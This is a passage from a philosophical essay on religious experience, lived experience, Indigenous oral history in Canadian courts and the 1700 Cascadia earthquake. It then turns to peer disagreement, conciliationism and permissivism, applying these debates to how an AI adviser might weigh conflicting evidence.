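- People have usually been wrong about such things in similar circumstances.
- Other evidence makes it very probable that the thing wasn't there. You may think you saw your neighbour in town, but not if he was in Australia.
- The thing probably didn't cause the experience even if it was there, because, say, your neighbour's twin was also in town.

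Swinburne thinks that these considerations rarely defeat experiences of God. Most people who report such experiences weren't on drugs. To use the third consideration, a critic would need strong evidence that God doesn't exist. Swinburne argues that the fourth could never apply, because if God exists, God sustains every causal process and so is among the causes of every experience.

That last reply proves too much, because it implies that God is also among the causes of an atheist's sense that the universe is empty. Being among the causes therefore can't be what makes an experience a perception of God. The philosopher Gale objects instead that Swinburne changes his method. Swinburne spends most of his book weighing evidence by how far it raises the probability that God exists, but for religious experience he switches to a rule that makes God's existence probable by default. He doesn't ask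 how much more common such experiences would be if God existed than if God didn't.

William Alston's *Perceiving God* (1991) builds on his argument that nobody can defend sense perception without relying on it. People form beliefs through *doxastic practices*, which are socially established ways of forming beliefs, with their own checks for mistakes. Seeing and hearing make up one such practice. Alston argues that Christians who take themselves to perceive God are engaged in another, which deserves the same default trust. A Christian who believes that God has told him to abandon his children can check the message against scripture, or consider what sort of person it is turning him into.

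In Alston and Fales's exchange *Does Religious Experience Justify Religious Belief?*, Evan Fales argues that religious experiences justify belief only if people can cross-check them and show that they come from God, which he thinks they mostly can't do. Alston thinks it is unfair to judge one practice by the standards of another. We don't reject a report of a headache just because nobody else can feel it. But someone who reports a headache is only describing her experience, while someone who reports that God spoke to her is also making a claim about something outside her experience, and we normally want a second observer for claims of that kind.

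Alvin Plantinga's defence of belief in God, introduced in the discussion of Locke's rule, doesn't depend on treating religious experience as evidence. He calls the belief *properly basic*, meaning that a person can reasonably hold it without inferring it from anything else. For example, she might look at the night sky and find herself believing that God made it. He thinks that if God exists, such a belief probably has *warrant*, his term for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

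### Drugs, brains and rival religions

Researchers can now produce experiences that people describe in religious terms. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported giving 36 volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in one session and a stimulant in another. By the researchers' questionnaire, 22 had a "complete" mystical experience on psilocybin and four had one on the stimulant.

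Swinburne can set drug-induced cases aside under his first special consideration. Alston answers natural explanations more broadly, by pointing out that seeing a tree also has a cause in the brain, which doesn't make anyone doubt that the tree is there. God could likewise be further back in the chain of causes behind a religious experience. Plantinga would add that God may have chosen to work through ordinary psychology.

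These replies show that a natural explanation doesn't *refute* a religious one, but it can still weaken the evidence. If we took away the tree, we would normally stop seeing it, whereas the volunteers' brains might respond to psilocybin in the same way even if God didn't exist. To the extent that they would, the experience has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A believer could say that brains capable of such experiences are more likely if God exists. Perhaps they are, though it is hard to say by how much.

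Religious diversity is a bigger problem. A Christian may experience a loving person, a Hindu of the Advaita school her own identity with an impersonal reality, and a Buddhist meditator the absence of any lasting self. Swinburne answers that people describe what they encounter in the vocabulary they grew up with, so we can often keep a vaguer description that doesn't conflict with anyone else's. *The Cognitive Penetrability of Religious Perception* describes a range of explanations for the diversity. The most sceptical is that there is nothing out there to experience, while others allow that different traditions are in contact with something real. Vaguer descriptions make it easier to hold that the traditions are in contact with something real, but they leave much less support for any particular creed.

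Alston admits that religious diversity weakens his case, and a review on The Secular Web calls it the hardest problem for him. He asks us to imagine cultures that saw the physical world in incompatible ways, one as separate objects and another as a continuous fluid. If nobody could show on neutral grounds which was right, he thinks each culture could reasonably keep the way of seeing that already served it well. He gives Christians the same advice. Plantinga similarly argues that a believer need not give up her belief when she learns that others disagree, since she may reasonably think they have missed something. These arguments don't help an outsider, who has no established practice to continue.

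### The Great Pumpkin

In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus waits every Halloween for the Great Pumpkin to rise from the pumpkin patch. Critics ask why belief in the Great Pumpkin should need an argument if belief in God doesn't.

Plantinga originally answered, in a passage Sider quotes, that we have to find out which beliefs are properly basic "from below", by starting with clear examples and working out a rule that fits them. Christians may count belief in God among their examples, and nobody has to count belief in the Great Pumpkin. Critics' next objection, which they called "Son of Great Pumpkin", is that if each community can pick its own examples, what is rational depends on the community, and belief in the Great Pumpkin would be rational for a community that worships it (exapologist 2007).

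Plantinga later replied that people with strange beliefs might be reasonable in a weak sense, since they may be doing their honest best, but that this doesn't give their beliefs warrant. He also denies that his account could be adapted to defend just any belief. He argues that if the God of Christianity exists, that God very likely wanted people to know about him and gave them the ability to do so, whereas a pumpkin that flies once a year gives us no reason to think we have a faculty for detecting it. But someone could add that the Pumpkin made us, loves us, and gave a few of us a special sense of its presence. Belief in this Pumpkin would also have warrant if it were true.

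Some of Plantinga's sympathisers therefore return to evidence that an outsider could examine. Faria agrees that belief in God may not need arguments, but thinks that believers need them to answer a newer version of the objection. *Return of the Great Pumpkin* (2014) suggests that the history and social setting of Christianity may be evidence for it.

In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), a reply to Swinburne, Plantinga says his main point was that nobody can show Christian belief to be irrational without first giving a reason to think it false. If he is right, an AI that calls a Christian irrational for believing without argument has assumed an answer to whether Christianity is true, the question it was trying to avoid. But the same reasoning would also protect Linus's belief in the Great Pumpkin in the comic strip *Peanuts*.

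### Lived experience and who gets believed

People also appeal to experience in arguments about illness, work and discrimination, where "lived experience" usually means what someone knows from having been in a situation. The most developed defence is *standpoint theory*, which feminist philosophers and social scientists such as Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins worked out in the 1980s. It holds that people with less power often understand some parts of social life better than people with more. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white households. They had to understand their employers to keep their jobs, while the employers needed to know very little about them.

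This goes further than saying that people know how their own lives feel. A servant who can predict her employer's temper, for example, knows something about what causes it. But standpoint theorists regard a standpoint as something people achieve, often by comparing experiences and thinking about them together, and they don't usually claim that being in a group makes a person right. Members of the same group also disagree, and the theory gives an adviser little help in choosing between them.

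Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) examines what happens when such people speak. A speaker suffers *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* whom an all-white jury convicts of rape despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

Doctors can make similar mistakes. In a 2016 study by Kelly Hoffman and colleagues, about half of 222 white medical students and trainee doctors accepted at least one false claim about race and biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted more of these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower than that of a white patient with the same condition. They were discounting a report of what an experience was like, which patients have the most authority to describe. A language model trained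 on what doctors write could learn to discount such reports in the same way.

Fricker's remedy is to raise the speaker's credibility to where it would have been without the prejudice. It doesn't require raising that credibility further, or accepting whatever the speaker says about causes.

### Long COVID and electrical sensitivity

In February 2020, a joint mission of the World Health Organization and China reported that people with mild COVID-19 typically recovered in about two weeks. That spring, thousands of people with apparently mild cases stayed ill for much longer. Some of their doctors suspected anxiety. Patients found each other online, and in May a group of them published a survey in which 640 people described symptoms that had lasted or kept coming back. The same month, Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who was ill herself, used the hashtag #LongCovid, and people kept using the name.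 The World Health Organization published a clinical definition of the condition in October 2021.

The patients were mostly reporting how long they had been ill and what it was like, and they were in a good position to know both. The two-week figure was weak evidence against them, because hardly anyone could have been ill with COVID-19 for months by February 2020. Their claim about the cause needed a comparison with other people, since fatigue and breathlessness are common anyway. Aranka Ballering and colleagues made that comparison in the Netherlands in 2022. About 21% of people who had had COVID-19 had a substantially worse core symptom three to five months later, against about 9% of similar people who hadn't. This suggests that the infection caused the worsening in roughly one in eight people who had COVID-19.

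A patient can be right that long COVID exists and still be wrong that he has it. When Joane Matta and colleagues studied nearly 27,000 people in France, most lasting symptoms were associated with *believing* that one had had COVID-19, and only loss of smell was associated with having antibodies to it. Antibody tests miss some infections, so the study is weak evidence about any one person.

Other patients' claims have held up less well in tests. Some people get headaches, fatigue or burning skin that they attribute to the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones and other devices. In 2006 James Rubin and colleagues exposed 60 such people, and 60 others, to a phone signal, a different signal, and no signal. Neither the volunteers nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which. The first group's headaches got worse during the sessions, but about as much without a signal as with one.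 When the phone signal was on, 60% of that group thought a signal was present, and when nothing was on, 63% did. By 2010, Rubin and two colleagues had found 46 blinded experiments on more than 1,100 people who reported this sensitivity, which together gave no good evidence that the fields caused the symptoms.

These people weren't lying, and their headaches were real. Expecting a headache can be enough to bring one on. Their reports were probably as sincere and detailed as those of the long COVID patients. The difference is that researchers could test the suspected cause separately from people's beliefs about it, and the symptoms followed the beliefs.

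An AI often has to answer before anyone has done such a test. It can then ask whether the patient is describing an illness or explaining its cause, and what evidence the experts have for disagreeing. In May 2020, this approach would have favoured the patients. If someone now asks an AI for help with headaches that she blames on her router, it can take the headaches seriously and suggest seeing a doctor. Switching the router off at night would do little harm, but selling her house to escape phone masts could do much more.

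### Oral history in Canadian courts

A community's memory raises the same questions over a longer period, after the people who had the original experiences have died. The leading Canadian case is *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (Supreme Court of Canada, 1997). Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed 58,000 square kilometres of British Columbia and had to prove that their ancestors occupied it before Britain claimed sovereignty. Their ancestors had left no written records, so the chiefs relied partly on the *adaawk*, sacred histories belonging to Gitksan kin groups called Houses, and the *kungax*, Wet'suwet'en songs and performances. People repeat these at feasts, where anyone can object to a detail.

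The trial judge admitted the oral histories as evidence but gave them no independent weight. He said they mixed fact with belief, lacked detail about particular pieces of land, and had been verified only by a small community. The Supreme Court replied that all oral histories are like this to some extent, so his reasoning would deprive all of them of weight. It held that courts must put oral history on an "equal footing" with historical documents, and ordered a new trial. It added that a new judge might well reach some or all of the same conclusions.

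The trial judge had excluded other evidence, sworn statements about each House's territory, partly because the chiefs' communities had been discussing land claims for years. His concern was reasonable, because people with a claim to win may come to remember what helps it. But the Supreme Court noted that an oral history survives only if people keep talking about it, so the communities could not preserve theirs without the risk that a court would decide they had discussed it too much and call it contaminated.

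The Court reasoned partly from fairness, since peoples without writing could never prove their rights if judges insisted on documents. An AI trying to establish what happened in 1800 can't use this argument directly, because an oral history doesn't become more accurate when nothing else is available. But it can use the related argument that where nobody wrote anything down, the absence of documents is hardly evidence against an oral history.

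In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada set limits on the use of oral history, saying it must not be "artificially strained to carry more weight than it can reasonably support". Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk grand chief, had refused to pay duty on goods he brought into Canada from the United States, claiming an ancestral right to bring goods across the border for trade. The Court accepted that he was a credible source on his people's history, in which he had trained from an early age. He still lost, because there was almost no evidence that Mohawks had traded northwards across the St. Lawrence River before Europeans arrived.

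Lower courts have quoted that warning often. Potamianos (2021), in *The Challenges of Indigenous Oral History Since Mitchell*, examined six trial rulings that cited it and found that four used it to exclude oral history. Four in six isn't an estimate of how courts behave in general, because she chose only rulings that cited the warning. That left out a well-known 2007 case in which the judge admitted a great deal of oral history. Some of the judges also had specific reasons. In one Newfoundland case, the elders' evidence went back only to about 1930, but the question was who had lived there centuries earlier. In another, though, the judge said only that oral history shouldn't be preferred to documents whose accuracy had been established.

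*Cowichan Tribes et al Admissibility of Oral History Evidence* (Sharvit and Wilson, 2026) reports that the defendants in a more recent case dropped their objections to admitting the Cowichan Nation's oral history and left the question of its weight for the end of the trial. One defendant, the Musqueam, was another Indigenous nation with its own oral history. According to *Bringing Order To Title* (Caouette, 2025), Justice Young held that uncontradicted oral history deserves as much weight as an uncontradicted document and usually needs no corroboration. Where the two nations' accounts conflicted, she turned to traders' journals, maps and expert witnesses, and mostly found for the Cowichan. The Musqueam protested that she had given their history little weight and preferred settlers' records.

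She had no obvious alternative. Respect for oral history gives no way to choose between two conflicting oral histories, and traders' journals were at least a different kind of source, with different errors. But the journals weren't neutral, and the Musqueam also accused the traders of using the name "Cowichan" too loosely.

Courts may be using oral histories for only part of what they can show. Borrows (2001), in *Listening for a Change*, points out that they can prove past events and also show what the past means to a people. Palmer (2000), in *Evidence "Not in a Form Familiar to Common Law Courts"*, objects that the Supreme Court treats the moral obligations in these histories as a side issue. A story about who may fish in a river could be an excellent record of a law even if it is a poor record of dates. No journal could overrule its tellers on what the story means to them.

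### The earthquake of January 1700

Geologists used to think that the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the coast between Vancouver Island and northern California, couldn't produce very large earthquakes. No sizable one had happened there since Europeans settled the region. But Indigenous people along the coast told many stories of shaking ground and of the sea rushing in. Hakai Magazine's *The Great Quake and the Great Drowning* describes how two scientists, Thomas Heaton and Parke Snavely, read a flood story of the Makah people as history. In 1985, they published a comparison of the story with the local geology and found the similarities noteworthy.

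Other researchers then found cedars that had died when the coast suddenly dropped and salt water reached their roots. The exact date came from Japan, where people had recorded a tsunami in January 1700 without feeling any earthquake. Scientific American's *Thunderbird and the Orphan Tsunami* explains that such waves are called orphans, and that this one had no known source until researchers connected it to Cascadia. Working backwards from its arrival, they put the earthquake at about nine in the evening on 26 January 1700. A tree-ring study confirmed the year of the earthquake in 1997, when the *Delgamuukw* ruling was issued.

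Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, in *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake*, tested how well the stories alone could date the earthquake. They collected 40 stories and found nine with enough information to estimate a date. One teller's grandfather, for example, had met an old woman who survived the flood as a girl. The team calculated the earliest and latest possible date for each of the nine stories, assuming that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years and that nobody lives past 100. All nine ranges include 1700. Their midpoints average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and latest midpoints.

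The 1701 average must be close to the true date partly by luck, because the midpoints are spread over about 190 years. The overlap is better evidence, but the ranges are 100 to 315 years wide, and the researchers already knew the date. They also chose their 40 stories from more than three times as many, partly for clarity and for details typical of great earthquakes. Four of the nine dated stories mention only flooding, which could have come from a distant earthquake. As much as 95% of the region's oral tradition may be lost, including much that might have supported or contradicted the pattern.

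The details help more than the average does. Chief Louis Nookmis of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation, who was 84 when he told the story in 1964, described the land shaking at night and then a wave that destroyed the people of Pachena Bay, while those living on higher ground survived. A great earthquake just offshore would cause both the shaking and the wave, while a distant one might send a wave but wouldn't shake the ground first. Robert Dennis, a descendant of Nookmis and a co-author of the study, returned to the original recording and found that it contained information, garbled in the published translation, that placed the event between 1640 and 1740.

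Many of the other stories describe a fight between Thunderbird and Whale, in which Thunderbird sinks his talons into Whale's back, or lifts him and drops him on the land. A judge who discounted histories because they contained mythology would have dismissed these. Yet some of them also describe trembling earth and rising water, and geologists have good independent evidence for both. The storytellers' ancestors knew what the night had been like, though not that one plate of the earth's crust had slipped beneath another. People can remember an event accurately for centuries while explaining it in a way that a geologist would reject.

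An AI could reasonably give Pacific Northwest oral traditions more weight because their accounts of the 1700 earthquake match the physical evidence, especially when they describe other disasters that a whole village would have witnessed. It should be more careful about trusting them on old boundaries and rights. An earthquake leaves dead trees behind and gives nobody a reason to favour one version, whereas two nations that fished the same river may each have had good reason to remember it as theirs.

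## How far to defer to people who use other standards

Suppose an AI has considered the prayer, the scans and the warmth the woman felt at the shrine, and thinks it unlikely that prayer healed her. It knows that many thoughtful people would reject its method because they would start from scripture or trust what she felt. It has learned nothing new about the tumour from them, but their disagreement might still be a reason to be less confident.

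Philosophers call this kind of reason *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the rest of the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* gives the example of a detective who studies a case through the night, concludes that Lefty did it, and then learns how unreliable his judgement is without sleep. He has to take this into account, even though it doesn't point to the other suspect, Righty, and a well-rested colleague with the same file could ignore it.

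### Splitting the bill

*Conciliationism* is the view that you should move your confidence towards a peer's when you learn that they disagree with you. Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* supports it with an example. You and a friend often eat out together, split the bill equally, and each work out the shares in your head. When your answers have differed, a calculator has shown each of you to be right equally often. Tonight you get $43 and your friend gets $45. Many people agree that you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

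If you calculate that the share is $43 and your friend says $45, you can't use your answer to show that she made a mistake. Christensen says this argument relies on the calculation in dispute. He discusses a requirement called *Independence*, under which you must judge someone's reliability without using the reasoning behind your own belief when you decide how much her opposing belief should count. You may consider your friend's record and how much wine she has drunk, but not your calculation that the share is $43.

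In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses an example about horse races to argue for a similar view. You and an equally good judge watch a long series of close finishes and compare your calls, but nobody tells you who won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you were a much better judge. You would be repeating Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, because all you have learned is that the two of you disagree.

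Elga's *equal weight view* doesn't always give two people's answers equal weight. On this view, when someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought it, before considering the question, that you would be right in a disagreement like this one. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and today is hot, you can favour your own answer. You can also favour it if you calculate $28 for a modest dinner and she calculates $280, because you would have expected whoever gave an absurd figure to be the one who had made a mistake.

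Giving someone equal weight also doesn't mean averaging your confidence with theirs. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident that a dosage is right, and an equally good colleague, working separately, is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, but she should become more confident. If both started at 50% and their mistakes are independent, she should multiply their odds (97/3 × 96/4), which makes her about 99.9% confident.

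### Whether being right counts for more

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. In one case from *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011), two people study evidence that supports a hypothesis to a degree of only 30%. Both misjudge it, one at 70% and the other at 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. It would be strange if this made 80% reasonable.

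Christensen answers that conciliationism concerns only how someone should respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself. Someone who misread the file before meeting a colleague has still misread it after the two compromise.

In 2005 Kelly defended something close to the *right-reasons view*, on which whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their view and the other person should change theirs. He later argued against its extreme form. Suppose a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. They are wrong, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, because she knows that people who have made a subtle mistake feel much as she does. Kelly now holds a *total evidence view*, on which the proof and the colleagues' opinions both count. A sound proof can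 outweigh one colleague's doubt, but when enough peers independently weigh in, their opinions can outweigh all the other evidence.

The right-reasons view would be hard for an AI to use as advice, since "keep your answer if it is correct" doesn't help anyone who is unsure whether it is correct. Kelly's criticism of the equal weight view still matters, because an AI that moved towards whoever disagreed with it could give too little weight to what the scans show. But an AI could also dismiss disagreement too easily. Catherine Elgin points out in *Persistent disagreement* that people who can easily dismiss a peer's disagreement lose a reason to re-examine their own position.

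### When too little common ground is left

Independence is easy to satisfy when you and a friend disagree about your shares of a restaurant bill, because your opinion of your friend's arithmetic doesn't depend on what the shares are. Elga contrasts this with Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion, but she also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights, and when doctors may withhold treatment from a dying infant. So she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and doesn't count her as a peer.

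An obvious objection is that Ann should set those other beliefs aside as well, because Beth disputes them too. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether she thinks mathematical ability goes with good moral judgement also depends partly on her moral views.

The friend and the oncologist could easily get into the same position. Each can see that the other is honest and clever. If they set aside whether God heals, whether scripture is reliable and whether feelings in prayer are informative, they have to ask whether honest, clever people tend to be right about God. The oncologist might say that such people tend to be right when they follow the evidence, and the friend might say that humility and grace matter more than cleverness, but both answers depend on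 the views in dispute.

Philosophers draw different conclusions from this. Elga thinks that Ann needn't suspend judgement, because the equal weight view gives no definite answer in her case. Christensen reports an opposing argument, which Hilary Kornblith has pressed, that Ann may still have an independent reason to take Beth seriously. Ann has such a reason if she believes that intelligence, honesty and familiarity with the arguments are mainly what lead people to correct answers on hard questions, and Beth has all three.

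Christensen himself worries about a more extreme opponent, who rejects nearly everything you believe, including that you can think reliably. That leaves you no independent grounds for calling him less reliable. If you had to give way whenever you lacked such grounds, he could make you doubt everything. Christensen suggests that you should give way only as far as you have a strong, independent, *positive* reason to think he is likely to be right. This is probably the better default, but anyone who already has an opinion, including both the friend and the oncologist, could use it to avoid changing their mind.

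Elga's position also has the awkward result that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them on related questions, and may even become more confident when someone they regard as consistently mistaken disagrees with them. He denies that this justifies ignoring opponents, since everyone should still listen to their opponents' arguments, and few people agree with their own side about everything.

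### Pittard on religious disagreement

John Pittard's book *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment* (2020) brings these ideas to religion. In a review with the same title, Benton (2020) sets out the argument for religious doubt that Pittard wants to answer. In a shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Capable people reach such conflicting religious beliefs that their ways of reaching them must, taken together, be very unreliable.
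2. A believer has no good reason to think that her own way is much more reliable than that.
3. So she has no good reason to think that most of her religious beliefs come from a reliable process, and her outlook isn't justified.

Pittard objects to the second step. He thinks it assumes that her reason must be independent of the dispute, and that anyone who insists on this will have trouble defending atheism, which many capable people also reject.

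Pittard accepts that people should give ground in *superficial* disagreements, such as the one over the bill. *Fundamental* disagreements come from differences in how plausible people find certain claims before they consider any evidence. Nobody can check all of these starting points before relying on them, because they would have nothing left to check them with. Pittard therefore thinks that a believer can sometimes remain confident if she has genuine *rational insight* into the truth or plausibility of her view. Emotion can contribute to this insight. For example, how plausible someone finds Christianity may depend partly on how beautiful they find the life of Jesus.

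Pittard gives the example of a game show in which a car is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows has no car behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the third. Sierra and Arjun are equally good mathematics students. Sierra sees that switching wins two times in three, while Arjun has a coherent but mistaken argument that it makes no difference. Neither can find a flaw in the other's reasoning. Pittard thinks Sierra can reasonably remain more confident than Arjun, because she has seen why her answer is right.

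Benton asks what follows if Arjun also seems to himself to have had an insight. If his experience counts, both students can keep their views, and little of conciliationism is left. If it doesn't count because he is wrong, then Sierra is justified by something Arjun couldn't have told apart from his own state, which is the old difficulty with the right-reasons view. Matheson (2020), in *Debating the Significance of Disagreement*, grants that everyone needs some starting points that they can't defend on neutral grounds, but objects that a starting point can be acceptable only until someone challenges it.

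Like Plantinga's account, Pittard's is of little use to an AI, which can't use a believer's insight as its own.

### More than one reasonable answer

*Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one attitude, so two people may disagree without either having made a mistake. In Kelly's example, you and I have the same evidence for a hypothesis. I am 70% confident in it, you are slightly less confident, and each of us thinks the other's confidence is reasonable. It is hard to see why learning that we disagree should oblige either of us to change our confidence.

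Kelly thinks a defender of equal weight who wants to insist that it does should deny that such a case is possible. That means accepting the *uniqueness thesis*, that there is exactly one rational degree of confidence in any claim given any body of evidence. In Bayesian terms, there would be a single correct prior, and any departure from it would be an error. Kelly notes that even Bayesians with strict views about priors mostly reject this, though he grants that there are formidable arguments for it.

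In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White asks why a juror should bother to weigh the evidence in a trial if it permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, and would apparently do no worse. Permissivists have replies, but his example does show that it is uncomfortable to believe something firmly while thinking that the opposite belief would have been just as reasonable.

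Permissivism is easiest to accept for small differences. Only a much bolder version would imply that the friend's 90% and the oncologist's 1% are both reasonable responses to everything they know about prayer. Christensen notes that permissivists may still have to move somewhat toward a peer's view if they think the evidence limits the range of reasonable opinion.

### Methods that recommend themselves

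If people have no neutral standard for comparing methods, they could at least check how each method does by its own standard. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), considers methods for turning evidence into degrees of belief. We can use such a method to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis calls it *immodest* if its estimate for itself is at least as high as its estimate for any rival. He compares a method that fails this test to a consumer magazine that rates consumer magazines and recommends a competitor as the best buy. Anyone who fully trusted the magazine would take its advice and rely on the competitor instead.

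So a method worth trusting has to recommend itself. But passing this test proves very little. Lewis illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller concludes that her crystal ball is reliable by consulting the ball itself.

Lewis's main example is mathematical. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods for predicting what kind of thing will come next. Each method adds some imaginary cases to the real ones and spreads them evenly over the possible kinds:

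probability that the next thing is of kind *i* = (*sᵢ* + *λ*/*k*) / (*s* + *λ*)

Here *s* is the number of things observed, *sᵢ* is how many of them were of kind *i*, *k* is the number of kinds, and *λ* is the number of imaginary cases. Suppose you have seen one pilgrim, who recovered, and the only kinds are "recovers" and "doesn't recover". The chance that the next pilgrim recovers is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, if *λ* = 2, and 100% if *λ* = 0.

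Lewis proved that, by Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family recommends itself on any given sample. When everything observed has been of one kind, that method is the one with *λ* = 0, which would make you certain about the second pilgrim after seeing the first. Lewis kept the requirement and blamed either the measure of accuracy or the narrow choice of methods. Stephen Spielman then showed that if the measure ignores circumstances that the evidence has ruled out, every method in the family recommends itself, so the test would eliminate none of them.

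Both scripture and science can pass the test, which is more useful when a source recommends another source for a particular topic. If the friend's church teaches its members to consult doctors about illness, as many churches do, he has a reason within his own tradition to believe the oncologist about the scans.

Conciliationism seems to fail the test. When Christensen wrote his article, he thought opinion on the view was about evenly divided, and he concluded that its supporters should not be confident of it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, describes the same problem for the equal weight view. The view implies that someone who is 90% confident in it should drop to 50% after meeting a peer who is 10% confident in it.

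In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) concedes that this refutes any version of conciliationism that applies to itself. He proposes giving ground on other matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. To answer the charge that this is a convenient exception, he gives the example of a consumer magazine that has rated itself first for 28 years running. A reader complains that it should judge magazines as strictly as it judges toasters. But the editors can't offer their advice as good while saying that contrary advice is better, so they aren't doing themselves a special favour by rating their own magazine first.

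Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that this reply still leaves the exception unmotivated. Christensen doubts that the problem is special to conciliationism. Nearly everyone agrees that you should become less confident if you have thought casually about something for ten minutes and many better-informed people have independently reached the opposite view after long study. That principle would also undermine itself if enough experts came to reject it. Dixon answers in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that philosophers' disagreement about conciliationism will probably never end, so its supporters can't simply wait for agreement.

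Elga's argument explains why a basic rule might have to exempt itself, but it doesn't help anyone choose among basic rules, because a believer could defend trust in scripture in the same way. Still, even if an AI isn't certain of conciliationism, thinking the view has a fair chance of being right gives it some reason to adjust its beliefs when well-placed people disagree.

### Choosing methods without knowing which ones work

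Michael Lynch proposes a different way to settle on shared methods. In *In Praise of Reason* (2012), he asks us to imagine people who must decide, before moving to another planet, which methods of inquiry its schools and institutions will favour. They don't know which methods will be reliable there. Lynch thinks they would broadly favour methods that people can repeat, apply to many kinds of question and check for themselves. People could find out if such a method was bad. If the settlers relied entirely on a book that only a few people could interpret, they might never discover that it was wrong.

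These reasons are practical. Lynch hopes to avoid the circle that Alston described by not using them to establish that observation is reliable. But a good reason to adopt a method is not evidence that its results are true. The settlers' reasoning also depends on what they most fear losing. A settler who thinks that eternal life may depend on a truth that God reveals only to some people could reasonably see a purely public method as the greater risk.

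Lynch's thought experiment adapts one from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or religion. Benton suggests understanding Independence similarly, as a requirement for reasons you could endorse before knowing which side of the dispute you would end up on.

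Rawls later developed an idea of *public reason* in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that when citizens decide the most basic political questions, they owe one another reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. They may also give religious reasons, provided they offer public ones in due course. *Agnosticism and Pluralism about Justice* describes Jonathan Quong's version, which filters out laws that people can justify only by appeal to religious belief or a controversial theory of the good life.

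Rawls's idea of public reason is about what can justify laws, whereas Lynch writes about methods of finding things out. A Catholic can follow Rawls when she votes and still believe everything her Church teaches. An AI that used public reason to decide what is *true* would be using it for a purpose Rawls never gave it.

Religious critics think that even the political version is unfair. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued in the 1990s that many believers consider it part of their religion to base decisions about justice on their faith, and can't treat faith as optional. Religious citizens therefore have to translate their views into other terms, which secular citizens usually don't have to do. Defenders answer that the political version also excludes secular philosophies, such as a utilitarian's theory of what makes life good. That's true, but the arguments it allows will probably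 still sound more like the way atheists ordinarily talk than the way believers do.

The same complaint has some force against Lynch. Public methods work well for the woman's scans, but they may be unable to detect whether God was at work in a single remission. If so, an AI shouldn't treat their failure to find anything as evidence that the friend is wrong.

### An adviser that learned from every side

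A language model has learned from both believers' and sceptics' writing before anyone asks it a question, whereas philosophers discussing disagreement usually imagine someone who forms an opinion and then meets a person who disagrees. When a user points out that many Catholics would reject the model's answer, the answer should hardly change, because it should already reflect that disagreement. If the model revised it slightly every time somebody said so, it would count the same disagreement repeatedly.

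The AI should adjust its view when the user knows something that it doesn't. Elga distinguishes deferring to someone's *information* from deferring to their *judgement*. If your weather forecaster doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should believe what she would believe if you told her. The AI can likewise accept what the friend knows about the pilgrims he met and combine it with an oncologist's judgement about what makes tumours shrink.

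Reading every side doesn't guarantee weighing them fairly. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) describes how developers often ask several people to label a piece of text, as hate speech for example, and keep only the majority's label. If a minority understood the text better, their labels are lost. Such practices have contributed to systems that disproportionately flag African American English as toxic. If developers handled judgements about religion this way, a model could learn the majority's standards without any sign that others had objected.

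A model's agreement with itself is very weak evidence, for the same reason that witnesses who share a source add little to one another's testimony. If 99 independent advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the advisers are instead 99 copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. In practice copies vary a little, so polling them can remove random slips, but not the errors they share. Models from different companies are presumably somewhere between copies and independent advisers, since they learn from much of the same text.

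People get their starting trust partly from their upbringing, and sometimes worry that they would have believed otherwise if they had grown up elsewhere. Developers can test this for an AI by training the same model differently, and it might then treat the opposite starting points as equally obvious. This is uncomfortably close to White's pill. It also makes Pittard's defence hard for an AI to use, because the AI's apparent insights may only reflect what its developers rewarded.

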